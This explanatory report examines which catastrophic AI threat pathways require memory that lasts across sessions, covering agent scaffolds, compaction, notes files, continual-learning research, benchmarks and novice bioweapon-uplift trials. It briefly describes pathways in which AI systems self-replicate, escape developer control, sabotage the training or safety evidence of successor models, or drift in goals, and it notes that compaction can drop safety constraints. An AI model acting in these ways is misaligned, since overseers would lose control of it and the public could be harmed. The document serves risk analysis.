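# Which catastrophic AI threats require memory that lasts across sessions

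## What memory means for an AI agent, and how to test whether a threat needs it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run programs, read and write files, search the web and send messages. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets in training and which ordinary use doesn't change. Many agents now in use start each session, meaning one unbroken run, from the same weights and whatever text they receive, and their working text disappears when the session ends. Researchers, governments and developers have described several ways in which agents could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, disabling the computers that run a power grid, or escaping their developer's control. Popular versions of these scenarios tend to feature an AI system with more continuity than many current agents have, one that works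 on a plan for months and gets better at it along the way.

How much protection an agent's lack of lasting memory gives depends on the threat. A harm that takes one afternoon needs no memory from the day before. If a person runs the project, that person can keep track of earlier work, and a plain notes file can carry a good deal of information from one run to the next. Separating the threats that already exist from those that would arise only with lasting learning therefore requires checking what an agent retains, where it is stored, and what each step of the harm needs.

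### How a session works

A language model takes in text and produces more text, in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model retains nothing between calls. The scaffold, the software around the model, creates the appearance of a continuing conversation by sending back the whole exchange each time with the latest addition at the end. Suppose a programmer asks an agent why a test keeps failing. The scaffold sends the model the question, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model produces a command to run the test. The scaffold runs it, adds the error message to the text and calls the model again, and the model produces a command to open a file. After forty rounds the agent can describe the program well, but all the facts it has gathered are in the text, and the model's weights have not changed.

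An agent can adapt without learning anything lasting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which responds to each change of temperature by a rule that may never change. The paper also notes that information a user supplies to a model does not enter its weights, although the surrounding system may store it elsewhere.

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains that instructions, tool descriptions, messages and tool results all count toward this limit. Once a request exceeds it, the model's provider rejects the request and the session stalls. A larger window only postpones the problem. According to the software engineer Osmani in *Long-running Agents*, even a million-token window fills up, and the model's performance declines well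 before then.

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the older part of the text with a summary so that work can continue. The summary always leaves something out. Anthropic's engineering article *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the choice of what to keep as irreversible and notes that it is hard to know which tokens later turns will need. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a survey of current methods, adds that a wrong conclusion can stay in the summary after the material behind it is gone. The agent then has little in view that would expose the mistake.

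Lost text can include safety instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists this among the risks that need no attacker, since routine compaction can drop a constraint that the operator set at the start. It also cites measurements by Hadeliya and colleagues (2026) in which refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70% once the context passed 100,000 tokens. That shift comes from length alone and would occur even if nothing were deleted. An agent that forgets is not necessarily safer, because its prohibitions may be among the first things it loses.

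When a session ends, the agent loses its whole working text. It "loses everything it learned", according to *Agents that remember* (2026), Anthropic's notice for a workshop on how to prevent this. But the working text may not be the only copy. In the system that Anthropic describes, a log of every event is kept outside the context window, and if the scaffold crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. This log is a record, and it becomes memory for the agent only if the scaffold lets a later session read it.

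### Six places that can hold state

State is the information that a later step of a task needs from an earlier one, wherever it is stored. The context window is the most obvious place to keep it, but text files and databases last longer. An agent can write down what it tried, what worked and what remains to be done, and a later session can load the file or search the database. The next section describes the products that do this.

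The scaffold and the tools can also hold state. A scheduler that restarts the agent every morning with the same instructions preserves its aim, even if the agent has no notes. A script that the agent wrote on Monday and can run on Thursday preserves a skill. AAIF distinguishes a checkpoint, which lets an interrupted run resume where it stopped, from a store, which exists to influence future work, though people often call both memory. A retry counter belongs in a checkpoint and a user's preferences belong in a store.

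The fourth place is the model's weights, which in most deployed agents hold only what the model learned in training. Developers can retrain a model on records of its use and release a new version, but the agent does not change its own weights as it works. Researchers are still working on models that keep learning in their weights after release, which would change this.

The two remaining places are outside the AI system, and discussions of AI memory tend to overlook them. One is the human operator. A person who consults a model on thirty separate days remembers the goal, the failures and the unfinished results, and can type a summary of them into each new session, so the project can carry on from earlier work even though the model may have no memory. The other is the outside world. A file that an agent changes on a server stays changed, a stolen password keeps working until somebody replaces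 it, and money in an account stays there. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on the security of long-lived agents, makes the general point that an agent whose internal model is fixed can still alter the environment that supplies its later inputs. The paper concludes that security should focus on the continuing system rather than any single call to the model.

A stolen password shows how these places combine. The password is useful because a server accepts it. Using it again next week also requires a surviving record of the password and what it opens, which could be an operator's memory, a notes file or a script containing the password. A threat that seems to require an agent with memory may require only that one of these records survives.

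### Continual learning, broad and narrow

Researchers use the term continual learning for lasting change in a deployed agent, but they disagree about how much it covers. On the broad definition, an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates while deployed, whether to its weights, context, stored memories, scaffold or tools. Whether an agent meets this definition is close to a yes-or-no question, but how effectively it learns is a matter of degree. That depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and abilities from the updates, and how well it keeps the abilities it had before. Persistence also varies by degree. A context window that can hold a three-month project would be persistent enough for that project, even if its contents were lost on the last day.

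By this standard, a coding agent that writes itself a reminder about a project's conventions is a continual learner, though a weak one. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses a narrower sense, in which continual learning typically requires the model's weights to change over time. According to the paper, most language models stay static after release mainly because training on new tasks often damages performance on old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) instead proposes that agents learn through stored memory and leave the weights alone, because repeated retraining is expensive, risks the same forgetting and offers no reliable way to undo a mistake.

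This disagreement is partly about what "continual learning" means, and whether a threat depends on it can turn on the definition. Under the broad definition a threat often does, and the required learning already exists, while under the narrow one it more often does not. There is also a real disagreement about whether stored text can do everything that changed weights could. One reason for doubt is that language models seem to cope badly with many interlocking new ideas that are only in the context window. A model trained only on century-old books would presumably become a better modern scientist by training on modern science than by reading a long list of texts at the start of each session. But much skilled work may involve fewer new ideas than that.

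Updates also differ in three ways that could affect how hard it is to keep an agent safe. A bounded update leaves the agent within some limited distance of the version its developer tested, while unbounded updates can let it drift arbitrarily far. An update is legible if a person can read it, like a sentence in a notes file. A change spread over millions of weights is usually inscrutable, as is a memory store that holds compressed numerical data instead of text. An update may also affect an individual instance, meaning one running copy of the model, or be shared among many. Each of these properties is a matter of degree, and they can occur in any combination. A short notes file for one user's agent is bounded, legible and individual. A nightly retraining run on the experience of every instance could be unbounded, inscrutable and shared, and the later sections on changing goals and on safety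 measures are largely about that combination.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and the pathways to one

Developers set quite different thresholds for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the gravest risks from its models, covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage or loss from a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) published the latter in May, it stated that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. In September it applied the *Preparedness Framework* to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates as the company's first model to reach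 the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

Whether a threat needs memory depends partly on how much harm counts as catastrophic. A single intrusion could conceivably cost a billion dollars in a day. Destabilising global systems would probably take longer, with more steps and more chances for defenders to respond, so someone would have more to keep track of. This is only a tendency, since a short action can set off a long disaster.

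Six pathways recur in the frameworks and in research. In the weapons pathway, a model gives a person or group the knowledge they lack to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. In the cyber pathway, agents find and exploit flaws in computer systems on a scale that could disable essential services. In autonomous replication, a model starts and maintains copies of itself without its developer's approval. In sabotage of AI research, a model uses its access inside an AI company to corrupt the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. In runaway automation, AI systems take over the research that improves AI, and progress becomes too fast for the people responsible for checking it. Finally, an agent's goals could change after release, through its stored memories or through changes to its weights as it learns, so that it no longer behaves like the agent the developer tested.

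The frameworks define these dangers mostly by what a model can do, and memory plays only a minor part. Anthropic sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for novel ones, for misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets, and for automated research. None of the four definitions includes memory across sessions as a criterion. OpenAI's framework mentions duration in only some of its tiers. Its examples for the middle cyber tier include both long, stealthy campaigns and short, aggressive ones. The highest tier for loss of control describes a model that can operate by itself "for extended, sustained periods of time". The tiers for biological and chemical weapons depend on the help that a novice or an expert receives and don't mention how long the model must work.

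Sienicki and Sienicki address the question more directly in an October 2026 article on how AI could contribute to human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of human control. They propose assessing five properties of systems that act on their own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. Persistence includes memory, but also scheduled execution, continuing services and multi-step workflows. It can even come from institutions that have grown dependent on a process, without any single instance running throughout. They conclude that persistence is "a dimension to assess, not a necessary condition for every serious failure", since one brief action can have lasting consequences and a process that runs for months may stay tightly constrained. They add that persistence doesn't require a desire for self-preservation, because ordinary design choices are enough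 to produce it.

The paper writes an autonomous system's potential to cause consequential effects as Π = g(C, A, X, P, S), where P is persistence and X is access. It presents the formula as conceptual, essentially a checklist of factors. The function g is deliberately unspecified, and the formula doesn't require every factor to be high or imply that more of any one factor always means more danger. One counterexample is enough to show that persistence is not necessary for *every* serious failure, but this leaves open which failures do need it. Persistence in the paper's sense is also broader than memory, since it includes an agent that a scheduler starts each hour with a blank context and that remembers nothing.

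Their method is more useful here. They break each pathway into transitions (a hazardous process begins, it has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, recovery fails) and insist that each link between them needs its own argument, because evidence for one step does not support the whole chain. We can apply the same method to memory. Several of those transitions happen outside the agent. Once a pathogen or a blackout is spreading, it spreads whether or not any agent remembers starting it, so memory matters only for the steps that an agent must still carry out itself.

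### Removing the memory

An analyst first splits a pathway into steps and identifies what each step needs from earlier ones, such as a fact, a password, a list of failed attempts, a practised skill, or the intention to continue. The analyst then asks which of the six places above could hold it. The next step is to remove the agent's own cross-session memory, either in thought or in an experiment. This memory consists of the notes, databases and changed weights that the agent could use in a later session. The analyst leaves the operator, the outside world and the context window within each session unchanged, and checks whether the pathway still works.

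*Continual Learning Bench* already does something similar with harmless tasks in six fields, including software engineering and disease outbreak forecasting. It gives systems a series of tasks with a shared hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent. Only a system that carries state from one task to the next can discover this structure as it goes. The benchmark's "gain" measure is meant to separate what a system learned along the way from what it could already do. Arguments about dangerous agents often fail to make this distinction. A capable model may succeed on its tenth attempt because it remembered the first nine, or because it could have succeeded on any attempt with a little luck.

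An agent's memory can be hard to separate from the outside world. For example, an agent that rewrites confusing code to make it clearer has improved the program, but has also left information that its next session can use. A workable rule for the test is to remove whatever the agent stored for later sessions and leave the effects of its work in place. If something is both, researchers should run the test with and without it.

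Each step then receives one of three verdicts:

- It needs no cross-session memory. The step works after the removal, because one session is enough or because the operator or the world holds the missing information.
- It needs cross-session memory, but written memory suffices. The step fails after the removal, and a model with fixed weights could complete it by reading text from earlier sessions.
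- It needs in-weight learning. Even good notes would not get a model with fixed weights through the step, and a lasting change in the weights would.

A pathway takes the most demanding verdict among its essential steps. If an easier route avoids the most demanding step, the pathway takes that route's verdict instead. The in-weight verdict is the hardest to establish, because it means that no possible notes would be enough, including better ones than anyone has yet written. It is most plausible for abilities that people struggle to put into words, like a good researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running.

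The result of this test can also change between models, because a step that needs notes with this year's model may fit inside a single session with next year's. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, so engineers added context resets to the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model they tested, did not do this, and the resets were useless.

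Memory can help with a threat without being necessary for it. If an attacker keeps notes, that shows the notes are useful, but not that the attack would have failed without them. Helpfulness still matters a lot, because if memory makes a harmful project ten times cheaper, more people could attempt it. If a threat requires memory, an agent without memory does not pose it, so a developer could in principle block it by withholding memory. If memory is only helpful, the threat already exists without it, and better memory makes it worse.

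### An illustration: the 100-hour migration

Whether memory is necessary or only helpful can depend on the length of the job alone. In a harmless example with invented numbers, an agent has to move a company's software from an old system to a new one. The work would take 100 hours if the agent never lost its place, and each session lasts 10 hours. The code already moved stays on the company's disks, but between sessions the agent forgets which parts are finished, why it made certain choices, and what it tried and gave up.

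Suppose that without notes each session must first spend 10% of the hours of work already done on reconstructing them. Write P for the hours of finished work after k sessions. The next session loses 0.1P to catching up and adds 10 − 0.1P of new work, so the total becomes 0.9P + 10. Starting from zero, this gives

P = 100(1 − 0.9^k).

The first session completes 10 hours of work, the second brings the total to 19 and the third to 27.1. After ten sessions the total is 65 hours, and after twenty it is 88. It never reaches 100, because with 100 hours done, catching up would take up the entire session. Now let the agent keep notes that cut the cost of reconstruction to 1%. The formula becomes

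P = 1000(1 − 0.99^k),

which gives 95.6 hours after ten sessions and passes 100 in the eleventh. The table applies the same two formulas to jobs of other lengths.

| Length of the job | Sessions without notes (10% cost) | Sessions with notes (1% cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 20 hours | 3 | 3 |
| 50 hours | 7 | 6 |
| 90 hours | 22 | 10 |
| 100 hours | never finishes | 11 |
| 500 hours | never finishes | 69 |
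| 1,000 hours | never finishes | never finishes |

For a 20-hour job, the notes make no difference to the number of sessions. They save one session at 50 hours and twelve at 90, but they become necessary only at 100 hours. The model, its skill and the kind of work are the same in every row of the table.

The limit on how much work an agent can finish equals the session length divided by the rate of reconstruction. With 10-hour sessions, the limit is 100 hours at a rate of 0.1 without notes, and 1,000 hours at a rate of 0.01 with them. Changing either the session length or the rate changes when memory becomes necessary. If a larger context window or better compaction extended sessions to 20 hours, the limit without notes would rise to 200 hours, and the 100-hour job would no longer need cross-session memory. If no notes could bring the rate below 0.01, a 1,000-hour job would need something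 else, possibly in-weight learning.

In real projects, the time lost may not grow in exact proportion to past work, as the example assumes, and agents can fail in other ways too. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's experiments with long coding projects, some agents ran out of context halfway through a feature, and the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. In other sessions, the agent found a partly built application, took the progress as a sign that the job was done, and stopped. Anthropic's remedy was much like the notes in the example. A first session sets up the project and a log, and each later session makes a limited advance and leaves a structured update for the next.

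Whether a job needs memory depends as much on how it can be divided as on its length. If the migration divides into ten independent parts, ten instances can each finish one in a single 10-hour session, and only whoever hands out the parts needs memory.

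## What current agents carry from one session to the next

Many agents in use in late 2026 keep some memory between sessions. Notes like those that made the 100-hour migration possible are now an ordinary product feature. Coding agents keep notes files, chat assistants keep profiles of their users, and some businesses give several agents a shared database. Most of the models themselves are still memoryless, because nearly all of this memory is text that the scaffold puts back into the context window, while the weights stay the same. The measured benefit of these memory systems is smaller than their number might suggest.

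### Notes files in coding agents

Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins with a fresh context window. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of text that the scaffold loads into that window at the start. One is CLAUDE.md, a file in which the user writes coding standards and instructions about the project. The other is "auto memory", in which Claude records build commands, debugging lessons and preferences it has picked up from the user's corrections. The scaffold loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory, so the agent starts work without a lesson on line 300, even though it is still on the disk. Anthropic adds that Claude treats both kinds of text as context, not as enforced settings, so a written rule makes the right behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

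OpenAI's Codex has a similar division. A project's fixed rules go in a file named AGENTS.md, while a separate memory feature, off by default, retains preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams not to rely on that feature for any rule that must always apply. *Codex CLI Memory Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex produces the notes. Codex starts small helper agents, running a cheaper model, to read the logs of past sessions and extract what seems worth keeping. A second phase consolidates the extracts. Codex also removes secrets and prunes stale facts. Removing secrets is a design choice, and without it the notes could include passwords.

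Some notes come from material the user never typed. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an add-on that takes screenshots, has a temporary Codex session read them, and saves the result as text files that later sessions may load.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, also keeps its memory in files. According to AAIF, OpenClaw can prompt the agent to save important information there before compaction. This protects against a poor summary if the agent recognises what is important.

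All these files tend to fill up with old decisions, duplicated facts and guesses, mixed in with current guidance. A person can read every line, but it becomes hard to know which lines to trust. AAIF warns that something an agent inferred during a task can gain the same authority as a rule the project's maintainers approved. Outsiders can also plant text in an agent's memory, which a later section covers.

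### Searchable records, user profiles and shared stores

Loading a whole file works only while the file is short. For larger collections, the scaffold stores past conversations or extracted facts in a database, searches it when a request comes in, and adds the best matches to the context window. Searching by similarity of meaning can return a passage on the right subject with the wrong version number or filename. As the database grows, an old entry can also rank so low that the agent no longer finds it, even though the record is intact. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting.

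Chat assistants condense conversations into a profile of the user and insert it at the start of each new conversation. ChatGPT's older system saved a fact when the user asked it to. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a background process that extracts facts from conversations without being asked and revises them as they age, as Vaughan (2026) reports in *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack*. Such a process has to infer how broadly each fact applies, since a user who picks Python for one prototype may not want it for everything.

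An agent also has to notice when a fact has expired, which models do badly. AAIF describes the STALE test, which has 400 scenarios where later evidence makes an earlier memory invalid without openly contradicting it. For example, a memory of the user's favourite local café stops being useful once the user mentions moving to another city. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 55.2% accuracy over 1,200 questions. Even after recognising a change, models had trouble acting on it correctly.

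Checkpoints have a narrower use. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves them so that a run can recover from a crash or wait for a person's approval. It reads a checkpoint back only when that run resumes, and it would restore the saved plan even if the plan was mistaken.

Shared memory, which many instances can read and write, has the fewest settled practices. Margalit and colleagues, whose work AAIF summarises, list four ways it goes wrong: private information leaks, outdated entries spread, contradictions persist, and people lose track of where an entry came from. They tested their own live service, MemClaw, and found that its duplicate filter could reject a correction before the step that resolves contradictions could replace the old entry. GateMem, a benchmark with 91 episodes involving several people in settings such as hospitals and offices, scores shared memory on usefulness,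 access control and forgetting. None of the approaches it tested did well on all three.

### How much the memory helps

The simplest way to measure the effect of a context file is to compare an agent's results with and without it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) did this for four coding agents running models from 2025, using 300 established programming tasks and 138 new ones from projects whose developers had written such files themselves. Files that the agents generated lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, differences well within chance, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files that developers wrote raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could also be chance. The agents followed the files' instructions and so ran more tests and explored more of the code, but this rarely turned a failure into a success.

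Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found the same with Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks over 288 runs. The results rule out an effect larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points, but a modest benefit remains possible. Khatri also found that the agents failed mostly because they lacked implementation skills, such as choosing the right pattern or connecting the parts correctly, and not because they lacked facts about the project that a file could have supplied.

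Both experiments used separate tasks in codebases that the agent could inspect for itself, which leaves little for a notes file to add. Memory should matter more when an agent has to discover something over many related tasks. *Continual Learning Bench*, introduced earlier, has this structure. It scores each system with and without its accumulated state, and reports how much of the possible improvement the state delivered:

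gain = (score with state − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without its state and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its full history in the context window. It gained 18.2% with a notepad it maintained itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history and 20.2% with Mem0, a product that extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant ones. A system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons gained 8.6% and cost more than three times as much as using the full history. The margins of error are roughly 3 to 9 points, so the ranking of close results is unreliable.

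The winning method was one long session, so it hardly counts as cross-session memory. It works for a few dozen tasks, but a history of several months would overflow the context window, and the agent would need some form of summary or notes.

The gains were also uneven. Agents learned a good deal in the sales forecasting tasks but almost nothing in the disease study tasks, where spurious correlations seem to have misled them. In another task, an agent answers forty questions about an unfamiliar database whose table names and formats change halfway through. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

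Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, ran newer models on series of three to five related machine-learning problems, with half an hour for each. In one condition the agent resumed its earlier session and files, and in the other it started each problem with nothing. The researchers scored the first valid solution and the final one on a common scale from 0 to 100. They also calculated a time-averaged score, which is the best score so far averaged over the half hour, counted as zero until the first valid solution. This measure rewards good solutions that arrive early.

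| Model | Final score, starting fresh | Change in final score with memory | Change in time-averaged score with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |

Memory gave all five agents a head start, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with a clearly better result. Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner with memory. On average, agents with memory led those without it by 24 points after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. No agent kept an advantage once the researchers adjusted for the timing and quality of the first solution, so experience had not made the agents better at improving a solution. Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs, so the small differences are unreliable.

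A resumed session contains old code and transcripts as well as lessons, so Qin and colleagues also tested written lessons alone. Every session started fresh, and the agent received cards summarising its earlier experiments, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. Compared with the unrelated cards, the relevant ones improved the first solution for three of the four models but worsened the time-averaged score for the same three. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of card improved the final result by similar amounts. At least some of the benefit of notes may therefore come from general good practice rather than the particular facts recorded.

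On tasks of this length, memory helps but is seldom necessary, because an agent without it catches up within the half hour. This may not hold for work lasting months, where catching up could take longer than the time available. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to real employment. It has 120 professional assignments of five levels each, and later levels build on earlier ones. The models' weights stay fixed, but their stored notes and skills carry over. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the assignments. These pass rates show that current agents often fail to complete a series of dependent tasks, but not whether the cause is weak memory or the difficulty of the tasks.

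### Learning in the weights

The main obstacle to learning by updating a model's weights is still catastrophic forgetting, which researchers had observed in neural networks by 1989. Adding a line to a notes file leaves the other lines unchanged, but each weight contributes to many abilities, so training on a new task can damage old ones. According to *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026), the most common remedy is rehearsal, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training. Other methods limit changes to the weights that old tasks depend on, or freeze the original model and train a small set of added weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a newer approach, on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's assessment of the model's own outputs.

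All of these reduce forgetting without eliminating it. When modules are added, the system can send a request to the wrong one. An update that corrects a single fact can also degrade unrelated abilities. Deleting one lesson from the weights, or finding out where it came from, is much harder than editing a file.

Samuel Knoche reviews two of the more promising designs, both from the same group of researchers, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* The first, Titans, adds a small memory network to a language model. When this network predicts the input badly, the system adjusts the network's weights slightly to store the new association. Learned rules control how quickly old associations fade. On a test that requires combining facts scattered through a very long text, a specially trained version stayed above 90% accuracy at a million tokens. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights,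 tiny by current standards.

The second design, Hope, divides much of the model into blocks that update at different rates, so that fast blocks absorb new material and slow ones retain lasting knowledge. In one experiment, a model had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model working from its context window lost most of its ability in the first language after it started on the second. A model with three levels of updating blocks scored almost as well as it had when learning one language alone. For experiments like this, the researchers converted an existing model with 8 billion weights. The largest Hope model they trained from scratch had 1.3 billion.

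These experiments mainly concern weights that change while a model reads. A company would still have to decide whether to keep the changes after the session, and keeping them is expensive. A provider normally serves many users from a single set of weights, so the same hardware can process their requests together. If each user had a different copy, the provider would lose that efficiency and have to store and load every copy separately. Computing the updates also adds work that ordinary use doesn't require.

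No major developer appears to have released a general-purpose model that changes its own weights as it works. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that training and use remain separate.

The coding company Cursor comes closest to an exception. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how it retrains its coding model, Composer, on its users' behaviour. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, checks the result for serious regressions, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the improved model's code stayed in the project 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Composer's weights therefore do change through use, but in batches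 and as one model shared by all users. The weights are fixed during a session, and the model does not build up a private memory of a particular user's project.

### Whether written memory is enough

HunterJay argues in the post *Prosaic Continual Learning* that written memory and long context windows will be enough for most jobs. Knoche presents a version of this view before questioning it, saying that an agent may not need to learn the way a brain does, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Context windows are growing, and developers now train agents to manage their own context. One such method lets an agent branch off to do a subtask and keep only a short summary, which cuts the text in its active context to about a tenth.

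The safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes the opposite position for hard, open-ended work. He argues that long-running science, for example, may be impossible unless the weights can keep changing without limit. Models' trouble with many interlocking new ideas, mentioned earlier, would matter most in such work, because discoveries build on one another. Knoche similarly suggests that a model working from its context recombines concepts it already has, and that changing the weights could let it form new ones.

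The two positions are compatible, since one is about most jobs and the other about the hardest. Measurements so far don't settle where the boundary between those jobs lies. In Qin and colleagues' tests, memory improved final quality least for the strongest models, which suggests that better training can substitute for experience on short problems. Khatri found that agents fail for lack of skill, but a developer could supply that skill in the next ordinary training run, so the finding doesn't necessarily favour learning in the weights. The translation experiment with Hope comes closest to a direct comparison, and changing the weights worked better there, though the model was small. *Continual Learning Bench* has not yet tested any system that updates its weights.

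Dorovatas and colleagues propose that an agent store new experience outside the model and transfer the most general lessons to the weights in occasional, carefully controlled updates. The agent could then use new lessons immediately, without waiting for retraining, and the external store wouldn't have to grow forever.

Knoche thinks working methods may arrive sooner than people expect, and suspects that several leading laboratories are already developing them. He bases this on results from small models, but many techniques that work at that size fail on larger models. He also expects such learning to appear first in systems where companies compute updates offline and share them among many users, because this avoids the cost of a separate model for each person. This prediction is better supported, since Cursor's system already works roughly this way.

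### What would count as a breakthrough

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the change occurs. At the first level, an agent adapts within a session and loses the adaptation when the session ends. At the second, it writes to an external store that later sessions can read. At the third, experience after release makes lasting changes to the system's own parameters, usually the model's weights. They exclude one-time fine-tuning by a user and new versions from a provider, because neither involves the system adapting continuously and by itself. Composer is a borderline case because its training loop runs continuously but each result reaches users as a new version.

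*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests these levels as one way to define milestones, and leaves open what order the milestones will arrive in. Each level describes a mechanism, not how well it works, so reaching one isn't necessarily a breakthrough. Products with second-level memory are already common, but in *Continual Learning Bench* the best system with an external store captured only about a fifth of the available improvement.

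A breakthrough in written memory would be an agent with fixed weights that keeps improving over hundreds of related tasks. It would reliably discard outdated notes and produce better final results than a copy that starts fresh, whereas memory mostly helps today's agents reach similar results sooner. It would also have to outperform the simple method of keeping everything in one long session, at least when the history is too long for the context window.

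A breakthrough at the third level would be a general-purpose model that learns in its weights from ordinary use, keeps its older abilities, and remains cheap enough to serve many people. It should also do work that written memory cannot support. To check this, researchers could give a frozen copy of the original model full access to the same records, with the best notes and search tools available, and then set both models the same tasks. Any work that only the learning model could do would be evidence that the work requires learning in the weights, though better notes might later overturn that conclusion.

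## Help with biological and chemical weapons

In the weapons pathway, a person or group wants to kill many people but doesn't know how to make a weapon that could do it. A model adds to the danger if it makes them more likely to succeed. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources available to them, such as a search engine. The model gives advice, and people do almost everything else.

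Anthropic's policy separates known weapons from novel ones. For known weapons, a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Novel weapons are new designs whose consequences would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The concern here is a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches this higher threshold if it can replace a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred world-leading experts.

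Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives priority to biological weapons that could start a pandemic. Chemical weapons would probably need many smaller attacks to do as much damage, which would give the authorities more chances to notice. Nuclear and radiological weapons depend more on access to materials than on knowledge, so a model's advice makes less difference. The report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. At that cost, a 1% annual chance of a comparable event would mean an expected loss of $160 billion a year in the United States alone, so even a small change in the probability matters.

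### The person keeps the project together

Making a biological weapon would probably take months, according to Anthropic's February report, and someone without expertise would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or longer. By the removal test, the AI system doesn't need memory that lasts across sessions to give this help. The person keeps the records, does the physical work and comes back with a question when something goes wrong. A new chat lacks only the details of the project, which the person can type in.

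In an example with invented numbers, someone restoring an old piano asks a chatbot 60 questions over twelve weeks and spends five minutes each time explaining what has happened so far, or five hours in total. A chatbot with memory would save most of that time, but the restoration can go ahead without memory. The explanations stay short, unlike the catching up in the 100-hour migration, because the person remembers the earlier work.

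It is uncertain whether people seeking these weapons need prolonged help. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out alone, though it thinks people with months to spend would gain far more from repeated help. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog commentary on the company's second report of that name, published in August, gives more weight to the possibility that one session is enough. A person may be stuck on only one or two points that a single exchange could resolve. If so, the pathway needs even less continuity than Anthropic assumes. In both cases, help with known weapons gets the first of the three verdicts, that it needs no cross-session memory in the AI system.

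### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial published by early 2026, which took place in Massachusetts in summer 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, and the rest to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Staff gave no technical guidance, and participants could retry as often as they liked.

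Access to AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Surveyed experts and forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

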